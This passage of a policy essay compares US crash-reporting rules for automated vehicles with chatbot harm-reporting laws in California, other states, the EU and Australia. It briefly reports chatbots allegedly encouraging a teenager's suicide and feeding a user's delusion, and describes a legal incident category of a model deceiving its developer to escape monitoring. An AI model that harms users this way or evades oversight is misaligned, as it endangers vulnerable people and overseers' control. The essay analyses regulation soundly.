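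At first, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and update the report after ten days. A 2023 amendment gave them five days to report less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The 2025 amendment abolished the one-day report, cut duplicate reports and added the $1,000 threshold. Companies also no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash solely because a vehicle was towed away. Totals from before and after June 2025 are therefore not comparable. Consumer Reports objected that the 2025 amendment did little about companies that fail to report crashes.

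In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in May, NHTSA kept the order unchanged and said it planned to turn it into a permanent regulation. The agency rejected proposals to collect data on mileage and near misses, partly because of the extra work. NHTSA estimates that the 106 companies named in the order together spend about 19,200 hours a year complying with it, or roughly ten full-time jobs.

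### Four crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA says the reports have informed many investigations. It opened one in October 2024 after finding four reports of Teslas crashing in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with the company's Full Self-Driving software on. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The agency investigated whether the software in about 2.4 million cars could detect poor visibility and respond to it.

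Four crashes among 2.4 million cars can't show that Teslas are more dangerous than other cars. But the crashes shared a circumstance that engineers could examine, and a police officer at one crash would not have known about the other three. NHTSA often needs only a few similar cases to act. In September 2026 it began investigating comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance software openpilot, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

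### More crashes, lower rate

Mileage is not essential for spotting a pattern like that, but it is for comparing companies. Here are two invented ones.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported injury crashes | 60 | 12 |
| Miles driven | 30 million | 3 million |
| Reported injury crashes per million miles | 2 | 4 |

Company A has five times as many crashes and half the rate.

The real difference may be larger. Suppose A's robotaxis sense every impact, while B sells cars to private owners and learns of a crash only if somebody reports it. If B hears about half of its injury crashes, its true rate is 8 per million miles. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with good data links may report more crashes than one without them. Similarly, a chatbot company that looks harder for users in crisis looks worse because it finds more cases to report.

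Crash rates also depend on where the cars drive. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets where its cars operate, but only 1.95 in Phoenix. If A drove in San Francisco and B in Phoenix, and both had 2 injury crashes per million miles, A's rate would be 70% lower than that of local human drivers, while B's would be slightly higher.

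The mileage must also cover the same driving as the crash reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates a rate of 1.67 incidents per million automated miles, but cautions that it counts only miles driven in California, while some of the incidents happened elsewhere. Including the miles driven outside California would lower the rate.

When a company doesn't publish its mileage, journalists have to estimate it. Fortune (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by the 14 crashes involving Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, and got one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla says the average American driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis appeared to crash about four times as often.

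But robotaxi companies have to report minor bumps that most drivers would not. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined 736 crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). If the same share applied to Tesla's 14 crashes, about three would remain, or one every 260,000 miles, and the difference from human drivers would disappear. Tesla's true share is probably higher, because the 2025 amendment removed many trivial crashes from the reports. The Teslas also carried human safety monitors, who may have prevented some crashes. Because the sizes of these adjustments are unknown, the fourfold figure is weak evidence of whether Teslas crash more often than human drivers.

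### Waymo's published miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million of those miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

Waymo did this analysis itself, using methods from peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers, and it has an obvious interest in the result. For example, it raised the human rate because drivers don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Readers can do this calculation because Waymo publishes the correction, along with its mileage in each city and the identifying number of every crash report it used.

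IIHS reached a similar result for Waymo's first 50 million or so driverless miles, finding 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. The difference in police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven much less. IIHS is not entirely independent of Waymo, since it relied on Waymo's mileage data and Waymo's website quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". But IIHS researchers decided for themselves which crashes to count.

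They could not do the same for any other company. IIHS counted 89 police-reportable crashes involving Waymo's cars and 50 involving those of Cruise, then a rival owned by General Motors, but it had no mileage for Cruise. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. This method works for every company that files reports and can show, for example, that collisions at junctions make up a smaller share of robotaxis' crashes than of human drivers', but it can't show whether any company's cars crash less often.

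### Tesla's redacted accounts

For nearly a year, Tesla marked the written account in every one of its robotaxi crash reports as confidential business information. It was the only operator of automated vehicles to do so, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Tesla argued that competitors could use the accounts to judge its progress and that publishing them would harm it financially. It also sought confidential treatment for its answers to a NHTSA inquiry, whose questions included how many robotaxis it was running (Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025)).

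In May 2026 Tesla released all 17 accounts. In six of the crashes, the Tesla was stationary when somebody hit it. In others it hit a chain, a trailer hitch or an electrical pole. In two, a remote human operator had taken control before the car hit a metal fence or a construction barricade. Tesla had therefore been hiding facts in its favour as well as embarrassing ones, and people who wanted to think the worst of its crash count had no details that could correct them.

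Once a company properly files a confidentiality request, NHTSA withholds the material until its chief counsel has ruled on it, so even a weak claim can keep an account of a crash secret for months. A regulator could instead publish the material after, say, 30 days unless it has accepted the claim. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Congress in 2023 that companies seemed to be redacting more than confidential business information, according to Torque News.

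### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA by video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, they tried to play a recording, but technical problems kept the dragging from showing. Later that day, Cruise gave NHTSA the complete recording and filed a written report that again left out the dragging. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that a second report, on October 11, also left it out. Cruise added it on November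 3.

By then the consequences had started:

- On October 24, 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing safety and the company's failure to disclose the full details of the crash, KQED reported.
- Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and, a month after the crash, recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*).
- In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and to file extra reports for two years.
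- That November it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaks the agreement within three years.
- In December General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, on which it had spent nearly $10 billion since 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*.

The two fines came to about 0.02% of what General Motors had spent. Losing the permits did the business far more harm, though California might have suspended them over the crash alone. General Motors blamed the end of the business on the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the evidence doesn't establish that the false report caused it.

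Cruise's written account of the crash described the human driver's part but left out the worst of what Cruise's own software did. NHTSA says it discovered the omission by watching the recording. A chatbot company could similarly leave the chatbot's replies out of a report, so a regulator should be able to demand the chat log.

### Borrowing the rules for chatbots

The most useful feature of crash reporting to borrow is a trigger that doesn't depend on whether the company accepts blame. Chatbot developers could be required to report when they learn of a user's death, hospital stay or serious violence, if the user's chats in the previous 30 days had touched on the harm. The 30-day condition would exclude most coincidences.

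NHTSA's broad definition of notice would also stop a company from claiming that it never learned of an event. Allan Brooks's emails to OpenAI's support team would have counted as notice, since an unverified complaint is enough. But they would have led to a report only if the reportable outcomes included serious psychological harm without a hospital stay, which is harder to define than an airbag deployment.

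Unlike NHTSA, a chatbot regulator should routinely require companies to report exposure, meaning how much their products are used. NHTSA argues that its crash reports are meant to give early warning, not to rank companies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. But its settlement with Cruise required mileage for every postal district every 90 days, so such reporting is evidently practical. Chatbot companies already know how many users, conversations and hours they have. They would also need to publish data on who uses their products and for what, just as crash rates have to be read differently for San Francisco and Phoenix. A companion app popular with lonely teenagers will have more crises per hour of use than a coding assistant, even if it handles them better, so the number of conversations about self-harm is a fairer denominator than the number of all conversations. The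 drawback is that this number comes from the company's own classifiers.

Confidentiality needs stricter limits than NHTSA set. Companies should be able to withhold parts of a conversation to protect a user's privacy, but not to avoid embarrassment. If the regulator wrote the public account from the log, the company would have no account to redact. Penalties could follow NHTSA's, under which each day without a required report is a separate violation.

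### Harm without witnesses

A crash leaves physical damage, witnesses and often a police report. NHTSA checks companies' reports against police reports, news stories and drivers' complaints, which gives a company a good reason not to hide a serious crash. A harmful conversation may be known only to the user and the company. A regulator could look for unreported cases in hospital and coroners' records, but only if staff there had started asking about chatbots.

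A crash also happens at a definite moment, so NHTSA can ask what the software was doing 30 seconds earlier. Brooks's delusion grew over three weeks, and no single message marks when he was harmed. In other cases the harm may appear months after the last conversation, or doctors may disagree about whether the chatbot, an existing illness or a drug caused it. Any time limit will miss some of these cases and include others where the chatbot played no part.

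Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because the police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades. Nobody has similar records of how often a friend, a therapist or an internet search makes a suicidal person worse. Even with complete reports and accurate usage figures, a chatbot company could show only that it was doing better than last year or than its competitors. To find out whether people would be safer without the chatbot, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and don't use it.

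## Laws that make chatbot companies report harm

A robotaxi company must tell the US government within five days if one of its cars is involved in a fatal crash. California will collect a yearly count of how often chatbots refer users to crisis helplines, but it doesn't require a company to tell the state when a user dies by suicide after confiding in its chatbot. European law comes closer to the crash rule. Australia's regulator has obtained facts from companies by sending them questions they had to answer.

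### California's count of crisis referrals

SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, covers "companion chatbots". These are systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. From July 1, 2027, their operators must report once a year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), each report contains:

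- the number of times the operator "issued a crisis service provider referral notification" in the previous calendar year;
- its protocols to "detect, remove, and respond to instances of suicidal ideation by users";
- its protocols to stop the chatbot from responding with material about suicidal thoughts or actions.

The report cannot contain anything else, and the office must post "data from a report" on its website. The first reports will cover 2026, so the state will learn about a referral made in January 2026 about 18 months later.

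The definition probably includes ChatGPT. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that the definition may cover general-purpose assistants even if companionship is not their main function.

A count of referrals rises when more users are in distress, and also when the company is more cautious. Here are three invented companies.

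| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with suicidal thoughts | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,500 |
| Referrals in those conversations | 9,000 | 3,000 | 3,150 |
| Referrals in other conversations | 6,000 | 500 | 350 |
| **Number reported to the state** | **15,000** | **3,500** | **3,500** |

B and C report the same number of referrals, although C made one in 90% of the conversations that called for it and B in only 30%. A also made a referral in 90% of such conversations, but it reports over four times as many as C because more of its users are in distress and because it also shows the helpline to people writing essays about *Romeo and Juliet*.

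The referral count can also make a failure look like a success. OpenAI has said in court that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. His parents allege in their complaint that ChatGPT also mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. Under SB 243, a case like his could add 100 referrals to the total, and the report would not show that the user had died.

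An earlier version of the bill would have made operators disclose more. According to the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), the July 2025 text required them to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject. It also required independent audits of their compliance. By the Legislature's September analysis, the count of referrals had replaced both numbers, and the bill no longer required audits.

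TechNet, a technology trade group, had argued that annual reports and audits would be costly for general-purpose chatbots and bring users little benefit. Cost is a weak objection to the first of the dropped counts, detected suicidal thoughts, because a company has to detect them before it can respond with a referral. The enacted law requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the results can't go into the report. A company that wanted to give readers a denominator would have to publish it elsewhere.

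### Other states and Adam's Law

Oregon and Washington passed similar laws in March 2026, both effective from January 2027. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* notes that operators there must publish the count online instead of sending it to a state agency. The three states' figures won't be comparable, however. Washington's rules on self-harm include eating disorders. Oregon's law covers only chatbots that, among other things, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics, so a product could appear in Washington's figures but not Oregon's. California's law also doesn't make clear whether operators should count referrals only to Californians or to all their users.

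Other states have passed chatbot laws. Nebraska's, which takes effect in July 2027, includes transparency duties, and Tennessee's bars AI systems from posing as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

In September 2026, California added SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Raine. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), leaves the yearly referral report unchanged. From July 2027, an operator that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations" must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. This preserves evidence that might otherwise disappear, but the operator doesn't have to tell the state. Unlike the crash-report rule, these duties apply only if the operator knows that the conversations played a part, which gives it a reason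 not to investigate.

Under California's law, when a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the operator can either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a helpline. This is weaker than the rule Lecher (2026) described in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, which reported that operators would have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

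The law brings back independent audits, with the first due by 2029 and another every two years. Companies keep the full reports unless the Attorney General has cause to request one, which then remains confidential. The public gets a high-level summary. An earlier version described by the California Legislature would have required the Attorney General to publish annual findings, including compliance rates, and to give researchers anonymised audit data. The enacted text contains neither requirement, although GovBuddy's summary still lists the annual report. The Attorney General must open a channel for complaints about chatbots by 2028 but doesn't have to publish the complaints.

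### Which harms count as incidents

Newer laws on the most powerful AI models have stricter deadlines, but their authors mainly had disasters in mind. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

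- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving a biological weapon.
- The developer loses control of a model and somebody dies or is injured.
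- A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A single suicide falls far short of the second category. Under the third, a lawyer could argue that a chatbot is out of control if it encourages suicide against its developer's rules. But the law doesn't define "loss of control", and the rest of the list suggests the term means a model that escapes human oversight, not one that gives a harmful answer. A delusional episode is even less likely to qualify, and a borderline chat would not. Hundreds of users reportedly asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, but those chats wouldn't have triggered a report unless someone had gone on to cause mass harm.

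New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses much the same definitions but gives developers 72 hours.

The EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold for reporting harm. It defines a "serious incident" as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to harms including death or serious harm to a person's health. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have to report these incidents to national authorities. A general-purpose chatbot usually isn't classed as high-risk, but developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets a deadline of 10 days for reporting a death and 15 days for reporting serious harm to physical or mental health.

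A suicide would therefore probably qualify in Europe if the developer had good reason to suspect that its model contributed. A delusional episode would qualify if it seriously harmed the person's health, which is easier to argue after a hospital stay than after a three-week delusion like Allan Brooks's. The insurance clerk's short story would not qualify, because nobody was harmed.

The developer first judges whether its model contributed to the harm. A company that attributes a suicide to the user's existing depression may decide that it has nothing to report, and the public won't know, because the reports are confidential. The AI Office could check for unreported incidents by comparing the reports with lawsuits and news stories, as American regulators do with car crashes.

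### Reports of child sexual abuse material

American law requires chatbot companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know about it. OpenAI's 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026 covered 126,226 pieces of content.

Those numbers are a poor measure of how common such material is on ChatGPT. OpenAI does not give the total number of images or conversations, which is needed to calculate a rate. It reports both uploads and requests, so an old photograph that ChatGPT refused to process can count the same as an attempt to create a new image. One person can also account for many reports.

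The trend is hard to interpret too. OpenAI sent 947 reports about 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024, and 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces in the first half of 2025. Reports rose 79-fold, but pieces of content rose only 23-fold, because OpenAI had moved from several pieces per report to about one. ChatGPT had also gained users, and OpenAI told Wired that it had expanded its capacity to review such material. An increase in offending may have contributed, but it's impossible to tell how much from the counts.

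The law requires companies to report what they find but not to search for it, so a company that never looks can truthfully report nothing. If the law did require searches, courts might treat them as government searches, which usually need a warrant. A law ordering chatbot companies to scan conversations for planned violence would face the same problem, but a law requiring them to publish statistics about scans they already run would be much less likely to face it.

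### Australia's questions to companion chatbot companies

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, can require companies to explain how they protect users. On October 16, 2025, it sent notices to the companies behind the companion chatbots Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. It asked about their age checks and safety staff, which models they used and how they tested them, and what software they ran on users' messages and the chatbots' replies. eSafety summarized the answers, which covered July to September 2025, in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in 2026.

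None of the four had robust age checks. Chub AI and Nomi had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation, while Chai had the equivalent of 6.5 and Character.AI had 37. Chub AI did not use software to check any of its models' outputs for self-harm material, pornography or child sexual abuse material. It relied instead on choosing models it thought were less likely to produce adult content. Neither Chai nor Nomi said that it reported child sexual abuse material to NCMEC or the police.

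These facts identify no user and are hard to misread, but eSafety's counts need more careful interpretation. Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm in the three months, while Chai confirmed 28 and Nomi two. Character.AI had far more users, and eSafety counted only reports that each company had confirmed as breaches of its own terms. A company can therefore keep its count at zero by having no rule about self-harm. Chub AI's terms didn't mention self-harm, so it had no such breaches to count.

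eSafety didn't test the companies' answers, and its summary is inconsistent in places. It lists Chai among the companies that did not direct users to help when they mentioned self-harm, but later quotes Chai as saying that it provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". In one passage, Nomi lacked software to check for self-harm in the outputs of 17% of its models. The description of the accompanying chart puts the figure at 83%. Readers could resolve such contradictions if eSafety published the relevant answers in full.

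The regulator also asked for the error rate of each safety tool. Chub AI had no error rates, and Nomi no longer recorded them. Character.AI said it instead measured prevalence, precision and recall. Outsiders most need those figures, but eSafety's summary doesn't include them. The regulator could ask for them in its next notice.

Several companies changed their products. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users and stopped offering its chat service to those under 18. Chai ended free access in Australia, and Nomi improved its detection of self-harm and child sexual abuse material. Chub AI blocked Australian users on October 1, two weeks before the formal notices. eSafety says it was already engaging with companies at that time. The notices probably weren't the only cause of these changes, since Character.AI was also facing American lawsuits over the deaths of young users.

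eSafety also surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, which gave it evidence that didn't come from the companies. About 79% had used an AI assistant or companion. Of those, 3% said that one had suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body. That would be about 60,000 children nationally, though the estimate rests on roughly 50 answers and the children may have interpreted the question differently.

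### The duties side by side

Of these rules, only the European one would ordinarily require a company to report a suicide to a regulator as an individual case. None requires companies to report borderline conversations.

| Law | What the company reports | To whom | How fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals; safety protocols | Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly, from July 2027 | Data that the office posts |
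| Oregon and Washington | Number of crisis referrals; safety protocols | The public | Yearly, under laws effective January 2027 | The count and the protocols |
| California, Adam's Law | A child's death or serious self-harm that it knows to be based on chats | A parent | As soon as practicable, from July 2027 | No individual cases; summaries of audits |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophes, loss of control and similar incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Anonymised yearly summary |
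| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | State regulator | 72 hours | No individual reports |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Deaths, serious harm to health and other serious incidents | AI Office | Under the code, 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health | No individual reports |
| Australia, eSafety notices | Answers to the regulator's questions | eSafety | By the deadline in the notice | Summary of the answers, with some counts |
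| US child protection law | Apparent child sexual abuse material | NCMEC | As soon as reasonably possible | Yearly number of reports from each company |

### What the First Amendment allows

American companies can challenge a reporting law as compelled speech. X challenged AB 587, a 2022 California law on social media, on this ground. The law required large platforms to tell the Attorney General twice a year whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They also had to give statistics on the posts they had flagged or acted on in each category. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment.

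Courts usually accept a law that makes a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, provided the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. The court rejected California's argument that AB 587 met this test, reasoning that a company that explains what it counts as hate speech is giving its opinion on a contested political question. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and found that California had demanded more than it needed to inform consumers. In a February 2025 settlement, the state agreed not to enforce these parts of the law, but the duty to publish terms of service remained.

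SB 243's count of referrals has a better chance of surviving such a challenge, because it records how often a notice appeared and requires no opinion about what users said. A duty to report deaths or hospital stays would have a similar chance. A count of "delusional" conversations would be more vulnerable, since the company would have to decide which religious, political or scientific beliefs are delusions. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by having companies count specific events instead, such as the chatbot claiming to be conscious or telling a user that it had alerted the company's staff.

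Risk assessment requirements are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. A few weeks before the X decision, the same court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content (*NetChoice v. Bonta*). Adam's Law similarly requires chatbot companies to assess risks to children. California can argue that the new assessments concern the company's own product rather than other people's posts, but it is unclear how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies.

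The court suggested less intrusive alternatives to AB 587, such as having a company disclose a sample of the posts it had removed, without explaining why it removed them. For chatbots, that would mean publishing private conversations. It would be safer for a regulator to read the sample in confidence and write its own account, as eSafety did with the companies' answers. The company would have to hand over information but not publish an opinion about it.

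### Public incident logs and notices to users

Three former federal consumer protection officials have proposed going much further, in recommendations published by Georgetown Law (2025) that focus mainly on sycophancy. They want companies to keep a public log of incidents and their responses. They also propose published response times, such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs, and mandatory public databases of AI failures.

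A log that lists remedies would show the public how a company tried to fix a problem, which none of the American laws above requires it to disclose. If a company recorded that long conversations had weakened its safeguards and that it had changed the model in May, researchers could test whether the change had worked. The log would need a fixed rule for what goes in, and entries about deaths would need the same privacy checks as any published case.

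The officials also want companies to notify users who received harmful sycophantic replies, with specific examples. Their model is a notice that the Federal Trade Commission made the period-tracking app Flo send to users after it shared their health data. Brooks would have benefited from such a notice. But Flo knew whose data it had shared, while a chatbot company would have to decide which flattering replies were harmful. If its software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of 900 million users, the company would send 900,000 mistaken notices. A notice could also frighten users who were still deluded. Companies should therefore notify only users whose cases a person has confirmed, using wording that clinicians have tested.

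The Illinois bill *SB3261* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) would have the Attorney General set up a channel for developers, chatbot providers and members of the public to report safety incidents. The bill went to a Senate subcommittee on AI and social media in February 2026.

Companies have supported some regulation, but most of it requires little public data about harmful conversations. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which would rarely require it to report a harmful conversation. In early 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots. According to the California Assembly, they halted it after child safety groups and others criticised the measure and the way they proposed it. OpenAI later backed Adam's Law, and O'Leary told Newsom that it "establishes a strong framework for advancing youth AI safety". The enacted version doesn't require an annual public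 report or data access for researchers, so OpenAI's support doesn't show whether it would accept either.

OpenAI's promised Community Safety Report is the closest it has come to offering a public log, but the company will choose the examples itself. Lawmakers could build on this by requiring a log entry for every confirmed death or hospital stay in which a chatbot may have played a part. Each entry would give the month, the model, whether the software had flagged the user and what the company changed afterwards.
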